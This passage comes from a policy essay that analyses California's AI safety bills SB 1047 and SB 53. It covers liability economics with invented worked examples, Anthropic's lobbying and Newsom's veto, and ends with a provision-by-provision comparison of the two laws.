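where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. When a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. In every other case the company spends too little. Once the harm exceeds its assets, making the harm larger has no effect on its decision. A developer with $50 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $60 billion disaster as a $500 billion one.

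Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies this to AI. If a system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. If humanity went extinct, the probability of a lawsuit, *q*, would be zero because nobody would be left to sue.

Lawsuits could also fail after smaller disasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how hard it is to trace a harm to a particular design choice when a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user may all share responsibility. The final text of *SB 1047* dealt with part of this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions back to the model, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. These duties applied before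 any harm, but they would also have made later lawsuits easier to win.

In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard that suits the average company. As a result, dangerous companies take too little care and safe ones take more than they need to. Regulation still works better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely enough, companies' assets are small enough, or the companies are similar enough.

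In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither regulation nor liability is always better and that it is usually best to use both. Each company then takes the level of care that the safety standard requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The state can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

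This gives some support to Anthropic's proposal, which also required little of companies before harm and relied on liability for the rest. But relying on liability this way works only if the threat of being sued still gives companies some reason to take care. If the possible harm is much larger than the company's assets, liability adds nothing in Shavell's model, and the best regulatory standard is as strict as it would be if nobody could sue. The approach is therefore least suited to the danger that SB 1047's supporters feared most.

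### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer can pay at most $50 billion. Its new model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion would cut the chance to 1 percent.

Society gains from the precaution, because spending $2 billion to cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But the developer would lose only its $50 billion in a disaster, so the same cut saves it 1 percent of that, or $0.5 billion. The developer therefore declines to spend the $2 billion.

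A negligence rule strengthens the developer's incentive to take the precaution, but not enough. If a court would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. It would save its entire expected bill of $1 billion (2 percent of $50 billion), but the precaution costs $2 billion.

| Precaution plus expected harm or damages | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
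|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Developer that pays for any disaster | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer that pays only if negligent | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The developer would need $100 billion in assets before a negligence rule made the precaution worthwhile, and $200 billion if it had to pay regardless of fault. These sums assume that victims are certain to sue and win. If they had only a 50% chance, the developer would need twice as much. A company that has just caused a catastrophe is also worth far less than it was before, so its earlier value is a poor guide to what it could pay.

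### Would SB 1047's fines have closed the gap?

Both texts of SB 1047 capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first breach, and 30 percent for a later one. If that computing cost $1 billion, another invented figure, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The developer in the example needs another $1 billion to $1.5 billion of incentive to take the precaution, and a first fine would supply at most a tenth of that, even if the fine were certain.

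Neither text capped a developer's total fines, so the Attorney General might have claimed several breaches at once. Four breaches would have brought the total to $1 billion if a court had agreed to count them separately. But the fines depended on the cost of training, which has no fixed relation to the harm a model could do.

The July fines would have made little difference to a developer that took the risk seriously. If it had to pay for any disaster, it would spend up to $0.5 billion on this precaution because of liability alone. Adding a first fine that was certain to be imposed would raise that limit to $0.6 billion.

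The fines would have mattered more to a developer that thought the danger was imaginary. It would spend nothing out of fear of liability, but it would spend up to $100 million to avoid a fine it was certain to face. Anthropic presented the freedom of such companies as an advantage of its proposal, writing that honest sceptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", though "at their own peril". Cohen called this line "jaw-dropping", and the example supports him, because $450 billion of the $500 billion in harm would fall on other people. Shavell's model leads to the same criticism. Companies that underestimate a danger take even less care under liability, and a regulator that knows better can correct the mistake.

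The narrower fines in the final text would have added nothing after a catastrophe, because the developer would already have lost everything it owned. They could still have been useful after a small accident, which might have been a warning of a larger one.

### The power to stop a model

A court order that keeps a model off the market does not depend on how much money the developer has. If the developer in the example expects a court to block its model until it takes the precaution, it weighs the precaution's $2 billion cost against everything it hopes to earn from the model. If the model would earn $1 billion a month in profit, a two-month delay would cost as much as the precaution.

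This is also closer to what Shavell meant by regulation, because a company in his model has to meet the standard before it may operate. His argument therefore supports requiring approval before release, as with drugs, or a power to halt a release, much more than a modest fine.

The final bill went further in this direction than the July text by allowing court orders over any breach, including the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under Anthropic's version, the state could have stopped a model for being dangerous only if catastrophe was imminent, and a 2 percent chance of disaster at some unknown time probably would not qualify. The developer in the example could therefore have released its model without the precaution, as long as its framework did not promise one.

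Even under the final bill, the state would have had difficulty stopping a release in time. The developer could have submitted its statement a month after the model was in use, and audits would have been annual. To act earlier, the Attorney General would have needed a tip from an employee or a visible flaw in the published framework, and would then have had to persuade a judge that the developer was probably breaking the law. The state would probably not have had to prove irreparable injury too. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that judges should presume harm to the public when a public authority will probably win a case enforcing a law that provides for injunctions. An order after release can shut down a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

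### What insurance and shared liability would change

Insurance could make a developer answer for harm that it cannot pay for itself. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would spend $2 billion on the precaution to lower its premium. Cover of $150 billion on top of the developer's own $50 billion would be enough.

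No developer has a financial reason to buy that cover voluntarily, because it would be paying a premium to protect victims from its own bankruptcy. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore argues for a mandate limited to catastrophic risks. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then lose money when another caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to check on its rivals. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

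Badly designed insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. If a policy covers the developer's first $50 billion at a flat price and nobody monitors its precautions, the developer loses even the $0.5 billion saving that liability gave it. Trout collects cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or helped them avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. But insurers have also improved safety. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s because they could not assess the risk of cyberattacks. The same article reports that insurers are now moving away from covering AI, which makes $150 billion of cover hard to imagine without government help.

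Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that never expects to pay damages has little to insure against. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI warned Newsom's advisers that insurance alone would probably not make companies bear the costs they impose.

Splitting liability among companies does not change a developer's incentives if its share is still more than it could pay. A quarter of the $500 billion, for example, would be $125 billion, which the developer still could not pay. Liability that reaches richer companies is more useful. SB 1047 let a court pursue a developer's affiliates, but only if the companies had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery. It also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

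Punitive damages, which Noema proposes and SB 1047 allowed, would have to come from accidents that the developer survives, because a catastrophe would leave it with no money to pay damages. Suppose the precaution would also reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. To make up the missing $1.5 billion of incentive, a court would have to award about $30 billion for that accident, 300 times the harm done. In California, the victims would also have to prove malice, oppression or fraud, which an honest but inadequate safety plan would not involve.

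Neither liability nor fines can solve the whole problem. A supporter of AI liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that liability does little to encourage safety research that benefits everyone. A developer pays for such research, while its rivals can use the results for free.

### What the regulator would have to know

The example makes the state's task easy because everyone knows what the precaution does. Anthropic objected that nobody had such knowledge in 2024. Suppose the state must choose among several $2 billion precautions, only one of which works. If a wrong choice merely wastes the money, ordering a precaution is worthwhile when the state has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. But if a wrong choice also displaces something useful the developer was already doing, and raises the chance of disaster to 3 percent, the state needs more than a 70 percent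 chance of being right.

The regulator therefore has to be better if bad rules displace good precautions. Anthropic feared they would, by "locking the industry in" to poor practices. One commenter on the Vox article doubted this, because developers may do more than the rules require and would be unlikely to drop a useful measure just because official guidance omitted it. The commenter thought a new agency would be worth having even if it had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of giving good guidance. That seems optimistic if safety staff are scarce and spend their time on compliance. But the July text was also less strict than Anthropic's criticism suggested. Each developer wrote its own framework and had to consider the state's guidance, but did not have to follow it.

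*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a later legal paper, partly supports Anthropic's position. It argues that even sophisticated rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system, and that scholars should pay more attention to what happens after harm. But it also finds existing liability law inadequate for AI. This supports improving liability law alongside rules that apply before harm, but does not show that liability can replace those rules.

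Liability would have covered some of the harms that SB 1047 addressed. The bill's definition of a catastrophe started at $500 million in damage, which a large developer could pay in full. At that level, Anthropic's approach could have worked well if victims could prove their case and the developer took the risk seriously. For harm far beyond a developer's assets, the critics are right that liability cannot replace a power to act before harm occurs, and the version Anthropic requested would have left most of that gap open. The fines in the July version of the bill were also too small to close it. Closing it would have required a power to stop unsafe models and a state able to recognise them, and the critics largely assumed that California could develop that ability.

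## Whether a stronger SB 1047 could have become law

Anthropic's main political defence is that a modest law does more good than a strict bill that the governor vetoes. SB 1047 fits this defence poorly, because Newsom vetoed the bill even after it was softened. We can't know how the July text would have fared in 2024, but the votes, the lobbying and Newsom's later choices give some idea of how much the amendments could have improved the bill's chances.

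### The votes

The legislature was never the main obstacle. Only one senator voted against an early version, and Tech Policy Press lists the final votes on the amended bill as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly, so a stricter bill could have lost seven supporters there and still passed. Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

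The Assembly never voted on the July text, so this margin is only a hint. But the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine after the bill became milder. By August the technology industry had been campaigning against it for months, and the amendments did not undo the campaign's effect.

### Who lobbied Newsom

Newsom took a month to decide whether to sign SB 1047. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, described the campaign on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous sources who also supported it. Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers and got one added to the bill. Elon Musk, his company xAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it.

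Californians also supported the bill, by 62 percent to 25 in a poll by the AI Policy Institute. The pollsters had agreed on neutral wording with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill. Even among Republicans, 53 percent were in favour. But few voters had thought much about the subject, and a governor can usually ignore weakly held opinions.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the loudest public campaign. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Their opposition hurt the bill's prospects, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Pelosi relied on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source AI. Li had also founded a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed.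 On the day Newsom vetoed the bill, he named her among the experts who would help him design something better.

Alexander suspects that private lobbying mattered more than any of this. He points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. He also names Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other wealthy opponents from Silicon Valley. This shows that the opponents had access to Newsom and some claim on his goodwill, but not that they changed his mind. Alexander also admits that he does not fully understand why Conway cared.

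If Alexander is right that the governor was repaying allies, both sides' arguments about Anthropic are weaker. The governor would have vetoed the July text, but he would also have vetoed almost any version those allies disliked, so Anthropic's amendments would have done very little to improve the bill's chances.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model answering routine questions would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

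Newsom was open to regulation, even by California alone. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Hardly anyone on the losing side believed Newsom's complaint that the bill went too easy on small models. Opponents had spent the year warning that it would crush startups, and its drafters had responded by limiting it to companies that could afford to comply. Alexander said that nobody had wanted a veto for the reason Newsom gave. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the veto message line by line and noted that Newsom had publicly worried about a "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. Michael Cohen, the safety researcher, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. Pelosi thanked Newsom for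 protecting small entrepreneurs, which was nearly the opposite of his stated reason.

More charitably, Newsom may have wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. A company that adapted a model for legal work, for example, would be responsible for its safety in legal work. This is a real position, and Ball took at least part of the message as sincere. But it is poorly suited to the dangers that SB 1047 addressed, because a terrorist who adapts a model to make a weapon will not comply with California's rules on permitted uses, and only the developer can take precautions beforehand.

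In his veto message, Newsom did not mention any of the provisions Anthropic had negotiated over: fines before harm occurred, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders, audits, whistleblowers and the deadline for reporting incidents. Taken at face value, the message therefore gives no sign that the amendments had improved the bill's chances, or that further concessions on enforcement would have saved it. But Newsom did call the bill's standards "stringent" and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, so strictness may have bothered him more than he spelled out.

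### What SB 53 reveals about those reasons

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had the feature he had criticised most. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the bill requires "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework. It does not extend that duty to small specialised models or distinguish between models that handle medical records and those that handle customer complaints. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei praised the bill partly because it treats large and small companies differently.

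In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote about balance, the experts' report he had commissioned after the veto, and aligning the law with any future federal standard. He did not mention smaller models or a false sense of security. So limited coverage cannot have been a decisive objection in itself, unless he had since changed his mind without saying so.

The obvious alternative explanation for the veto is that Newsom found SB 1047 too strict. Winshell describes SB 53, which Newsom signed, as having traded away safety and liability provisions, and Jack Clark welcomed it in The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules* for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". If Newsom would accept a light bill for large developers but not a strict one, Amodei's political judgement looks good. The July text of SB 1047 was stricter than the version Newsom vetoed, at least on fines, and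 would presumably have had less chance of becoming law.

However, other things had changed besides strictness. Newsom had asked in 2024 for rules grounded in evidence, and by 2025 he could cite a report from his own experts. Lack of evidence is the only objection in the veto message that his later conduct supports. Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for working with him to refine SB 53, whereas in 2024, if Cohen is right, Newsom never asked for the broader bill he later said he wanted. California's Democrats in Congress had criticised SB 1047, and The Hill reported that SB 53 had a better reception. Congress had also gone another year without passing a law of its own.

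The governor may have signed the 2025 bill because it was weaker, because he helped write it, or because his friends were no longer calling him about the issue. The comparison is good evidence that the main stated reason for the veto was not the real one, but weaker evidence that enforcement was the real reason.

### Amodei's account

Amodei gave his account in December 2026 in a reply to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. He understood Bullock's article to mean that Anthropic's conduct did not match its public positions. According to 凤凰网's translation, Amodei called SB 1047 a formative experience. He said social media posts had made the bill look very likely to pass, at least early on, but he found that the real politics had little to do with that impression.

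His confidence that the original version could never have become law depends on the premise that the bill needed at least one large AI company to become neutral. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. He says that while working on the amendments he read sceptics such as Ball and studied economic theories of how industries capture their regulators. He believes that Anthropic nearly persuaded the other companies to soften their opposition.

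This testimony comes from the person whose judgement is in question, more than two years later, when he had good reason to want the decision to look sound. The public record shows that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill to the end, and that Newsom vetoed it, as he says. The near-success he describes with the other companies would be the most interesting part if someone else confirmed it, because it would mean that a compromise had been within reach. But OpenAI publicly opposed the bill within a week of the amendments, which suggests that a compromise was not very near.

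The strongest evidence for Amodei is that the governor vetoed the weaker bill. It is hard to imagine a governor rejecting a bill that allows fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but signing one that allows them much earlier. The veto also counts against Amodei's strategy, since the amendments were supposed to produce a bill that could become law.

There is some evidence that he was too pessimistic about the amended version. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave it a 46 percent chance of becoming law in mid-September, when all three large companies already opposed it. The price fell to 20 percent on 17 September, when Newsom made his "chilling effect" remark. Ball thought the traders were naive throughout, and a thinly traded market is a crude measure. Still, until Newsom spoke, people betting their own money thought the amended bill had a real chance. There is no comparable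 price for the July text.

### Whether the advocates overreached

Amodei also makes the larger accusation that safety advocates unintentionally helped build a lasting, polarised coalition against regulation by pushing a bill that was too strong and making the online argument about it too tribal. He says this coalition shaped much of the politics of 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic was mostly on the defensive. Anthropic resisted several attempts to override state laws and funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against strict AI rules.

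He had already made this argument for Anthropic in his August 2024 letter to Newsom, which blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents. The letter argued that rules to prevent catastrophe should impose no unnecessary burden, and that the proponents had "underrated this issue until very late in the process". The friendlier reception of SB 53 is also consistent with this explanation.

The advocates also misjudged what would follow the veto. Many warned the industry that it had rejected the best deal it would ever get. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host sympathetic to AI safety, asked whether advocates should join unions and actors in backing a much broader bill. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, expected California's next attempt to be far worse for the industry. Ball advised the advocates to break SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as transparency or whistleblower protection. SB 53 came much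 closer to his advice than to the threats.

But several facts suggest that a milder bill in 2024 would have provoked nearly as much hostility, contrary to the assumption behind the accusation. The main opponents still opposed the bill after the August amendments. Some of the most effective attacks were about small companies and academics, whom the bill would rarely have covered. And when Anthropic backed the much lighter SB 53, David Sacks still accused the company of regulatory capture.

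Amodei recalls that one investor made extreme threats, which he compares to the mafia's, to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 completely. This story is awkward for him because opponents like that investor were not asking for a milder bill.

It is also unclear how much the companies stood to lose. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in technology shares on 17 September, when the bill's chances fell by more than half, or on the first trading day after the veto. This included Nvidia, which would suffer if the bill slowed AI development. Share prices are noisy, and they are weak evidence of the costs to a private company such as OpenAI. But the hostility seems out of proportion to what investors thought was at stake, and cutting another clause or two would probably not have ended it. Advocates may well have made the coalition angrier, but its members had their own money and their own reasons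 to oppose the bill.

### Whether Anthropic could have backed the bill as it stood

Critics say Anthropic could have supported the July text without conditions. In one online exchange, a defender of Anthropic said it had tried to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could, but conceded that Newsom had vetoed the weaker one anyway. A sceptic asked how the leadership could have been so confident that the first bill was hopeless. The sceptic argued that strong support from one of about three leading AI companies would have helped, and that Anthropic could at least have said the bill was good as written, even while others negotiated. The defender replied that such judgements take political expertise and a lot of specific context, which is true but does not explain why the leadership was so confident.

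If a company had to be large for its support to count, as Amodei's later account suggests, Anthropic's support could not have counted. Musk's support is a rough test of this. He was the most famous businessman in the country, owned an AI company, and had credibility with people who dislike regulation, but his endorsement did not save even the amended bill.

Anthropic also had a more basic reason not to call the July text good as written, as the sceptic wanted. It thought parts of the bill were bad policy, so the praise would have been dishonest. If it believed the bill was flawed but better than nothing, it could have said that, but in July it did not.

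The August letter is harder to defend on political grounds. By then the bargaining was over, yet Amodei followed his cautious approval with about a page of remaining worries. A governor looking for a justification to veto the bill could have found one in the letter, since even the friendliest established developer was unsure.

There is no sign that Newsom used the letter as cover for his veto. He did not cite Anthropic or repeat its specific worries, and his main argument contradicted the letter, which had presented the focus on expensive models as a point in the bill's favour. Anthropic also wrote that the compliance burden was feasible and that its fears for innovation had been "greatly reduced", which should have reassured someone worried about a chilling effect. Nobody has published what Amodei told Newsom by phone. It is plausible that the letter gave Newsom cover, but for now the only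 evidence is the letter's tone.

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who wants oversight of massive corporations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Clark's reaction was much gentler. He called the bill "a promising first step" and found it "welcome news" that Newsom agreed on the need to work out the right rules. Mowshowitz thought this was sensible diplomacy for someone in Clark's position. It also kept Anthropic on good terms with Newsom, who would decide on the next bill.

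### The choice as a bet

The claim that a passable law beats a vetoed one is sometimes true and sometimes false, depending on the odds and on how good each law would be. All the values in this example are invented. Suppose a strong law is worth 100, a weak law 30 and no law nothing. The weak bill has a 90 percent chance of becoming law, so its expected value is

0.9 × 30 = 27.

If the strong bill passes with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p*. It is the better bet only if *p* is above 27 percent.

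That threshold rises with the value of the weak law. Someone who thinks published safety frameworks achieve little might value the weak law at 10, and would then prefer the strong bill if its chance of passing were above 9 percent. Someone who values the weak law at 60 would want a chance above 54 percent. Two people who agree on the strong bill's chances in Sacramento can therefore still disagree about Anthropic's lobbying, because they differ on what a transparency law does.

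The 90 percent figure fits a bill like SB 53 better than it fits the amended SB 1047, a compromise with much worse odds of becoming law. Suppose the amended bill was worth 60 and the July text was worth 100. Traders gave the amended bill a 46 percent chance in mid-September, so its expected value was 27.6, and the July text would have needed about a 28 percent chance to match it. Amodei thought the July text's chance was about zero. If he was roughly right, amending the bill was the better choice, even though the amended bill did not become law.

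The answer changes if Newsom was going to listen to the bill's opponents whatever the text said. Suppose the amended bill had a 20 percent chance of becoming law and the July text 15 percent. Their expected values would then be 12 and 15, and the concessions would have been a mistake. With these values, the amendments had to raise the chance of passage by at least two-thirds to be worth making. Even when both chances are low, the comparison depends on their ratio.

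By this measure, Anthropic's hesitation in August looks worse than its amendments. If unreserved support had raised the chance of a bill worth 60 becoming law by even five percentage points, it would have added 3 to the expected value without weakening the bill.

### Adding later laws

The example so far assumes that passing one law has no effect on later ones, which neither side believes. Suppose passing the weak law changes the expected value of later laws by *d*. Amodei thinks *d* is positive for SB 53, and the critics think it is negative. The weak bill is then worth 0.9 × (30 + *d*), and the strong bill needs at least a 27 percent chance of becoming law, plus 0.9 percentage points for every unit of *d*.

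| Effect of the weak law on later laws (*d*) | Expected value of the weak bill | Chance the strong bill needs | Better bet if the strong bill has a 20% chance | Better bet if it has a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 9 | 9% | Strong | Strong |
| 0 | 27 | 27% | Weak | Strong |
| +20 | 45 | 45% | Weak | Weak |

If the strong bill has a 20 percent chance of passing, the weak one is the better bet unless it hinders later laws. At 35 percent, the strong bill is better unless the weak one would help later laws. The sign of *d* can therefore change which bill is better, even if everyone agrees about the odds in 2024. If *d* is −30, the weak law does as much harm later as it does good now, so any chance of passing the strong one is worth taking. The table leaves out how a strong law would affect later ones. Other states might copy it, or Congress might override it.

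A failed bill can also affect later laws, and Amodei's claim about overreach concerns this effect. If the weak law again has no effect on later ones, but the defeat of a strong bill unites its enemies and causes a loss of 20, the strong bill needs about a 39 percent chance of passing instead of 27 percent.

But a defeat can also help. After the veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 said the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Wiener argued that it had forced the large developers to specify which protections they could offer. Within a year, the working group that Newsom set up after the veto had led to SB 53. If losing with a strong bill brings an even chance of a weak law soon afterwards, the loss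 is worth 15 rather than 0, and the strong bill needs only about a 14 percent chance of becoming law.

The same veto may have led both to SB 53, which California enacted a year later, and to the gains made by opponents of regulation, who came out of the fight richer, better organised and more confident. In his argument, Amodei has done least to prove how much of those gains came from the advocates and how much from the opponents' own victory.

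## What SB 53 kept and dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement that large developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. It dropped the rules that would have let the state or a court decide whether the framework was good enough. SB 53 also lacks the liability rule at the centre of the lighter model Anthropic proposed in 2024, although critics say later bills copied that model.

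### The two texts side by side

The middle column of the table follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version Newsom vetoed. The last column follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the signed law in an online archive of AI legislation. In that column, a "large developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

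| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large developers |
| Definition of catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
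| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish it; the Attorney General may see the unredacted copy | Write, follow and publish it; no right for the Attorney General to see the unredacted copy |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes, with a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None |
| Liability after harm | The Attorney General may seek damages and punitive damages; the framework's quality helps decide whether care was reasonable | No new liability; existing law still applies |
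| Grounds for the Attorney General to sue | Any breach | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or failure to follow the developer's own framework |
| Court orders against a developer | The Attorney General may seek one for any breach; employees may seek one over breaches of the whistleblower rules | Mentioned only for employees, over breaches of the whistleblower rules |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large developers only; no harm needed |
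| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None; a large developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; new: within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
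| Report on each new model | Statement to the Attorney General within 30 days of first use | New: public report at or before release |
| Internal use of models | Same safety duties as for release | New: confidential summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency issues binding rules | A state department advises the legislature |
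| Cloud customers | Operators must identify those who could train a covered model | No requirement |
| City and county rules | Unaffected | New: overrides local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since January 2025 |

Suppose a developer publishes a framework with weak tests, follows it fully and releases a model that helps someone attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued in court that the developer had not taken reasonable care and sought damages for the attack. Under SB 53, a developer that reported the attack on time and made no false statements would not have violated the law, though victims could still sue for ordinary negligence.

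SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The vetoed bill tied its main fines to harm or an imminent threat, but SB 53 allows a fine before either occurs if a developer publishes no framework, lies about it or ignores it. These are almost exactly the cases in which Anthropic had accepted pre-harm enforcement in its July 2024 letter. However, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, while the maximum for a first breach of SB 1047 was at least $10 million.

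The fines also apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a model above the computing threshold must report incidents and publish a basic notice of the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. A startup that spent $200 million on training before it had any customers would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements, but would have to meet few of SB 53's.

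The public learns more about each model under SB 53, which requires developers to report publicly on every release. SB 1047 would have required them only to keep their test records and publish the auditor's findings. The bills' rules on internal use are harder to compare. SB 1047 would have required reasonable safeguards before a company used a model in its own research, while SB 53 only requires the company to send the state a summary of the risks it has assessed.

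### The working group's report

The leaders of Newsom's working group were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. They did not endorse any bill. Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, summed up their advice as "trust, but verify".

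To argue for disclosure, the report cited tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. It said AI developers likewise know the most about their own models, so lawmakers need to see what they have found. But it said disclosure was not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. It called outside risk assessment "essential" because thousands of outsiders can look for problems, they will notice different ones from the company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. Its example was the energy industry, whose internal forecasts of serious harm might have led to earlier action if independent bodies had examined them.

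The group also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law. It recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It accepted computing power as a first filter for coverage and warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models.

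SB 53 follows much of this advice, but it has a revenue threshold. It also does not require outside assessment, so it follows the "verify" part of "trust, but verify" less closely than the "trust" part.

Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar would become its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment may make readers suspicious of the report, but the report recommended more than the legislature enacted, and Anthropic had not requested compulsory outside assessment in 2024.

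### From the July bill to the signed law

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the working group reported, and said he wanted to work with "all stakeholders" to refine them. He had already ruled out liability, the most contested part of SB 1047. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended one social media message about the amendments with the words "No liability".

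On 16 July the bill reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which made it stricter. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. He also agreed to the 24-hour deadline for emergencies and to a rule that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The committee loosened the bill in one way, by exempting companies with revenue under $100 million. The clearest link to Anthropic in the documents behind SB 53 is the committee's note that Anthropic had used the same figure in its own transparency proposal, published nine days earlier.

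Amendments then cut the bill back, first in the Appropriations Committee on 29 August and much more extensively on 5 September. The privacy committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, listed the cuts and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The analysis called the new enforcement rules much more lenient than SB 1047's.

The committee printed a joint letter from three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups still opposed the amended bill, so their letter shows what they wanted from the bill but not which cuts they had caused.

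| Change by September 2025 | Who is on record as wanting it |
|---|---|
| Audits from 2030 removed | Nobody by name |
| Maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | The trade groups, which thought even $1 million excessive for a paperwork error |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties raised from $100 million to $500 million | Nobody by name; the trade groups opposed singling out large companies |
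| Contractors and most employees lose the new whistleblower protection | The trade groups opposed special rules for AI; a co-sponsor says AI companies pressed for limits |
| Theft of a model reportable only if someone is hurt | Nobody by name |
| Internal-use assessments kept from the public | The trade groups wanted more secrecy for sensitive information |
| Less detail in frameworks and reports | The trade groups, which thanked Wiener for the change |
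| Attorney General loses the power to update who is covered | Nobody by name |
| Rule on disclosing shutdown ability removed | Nobody by name |

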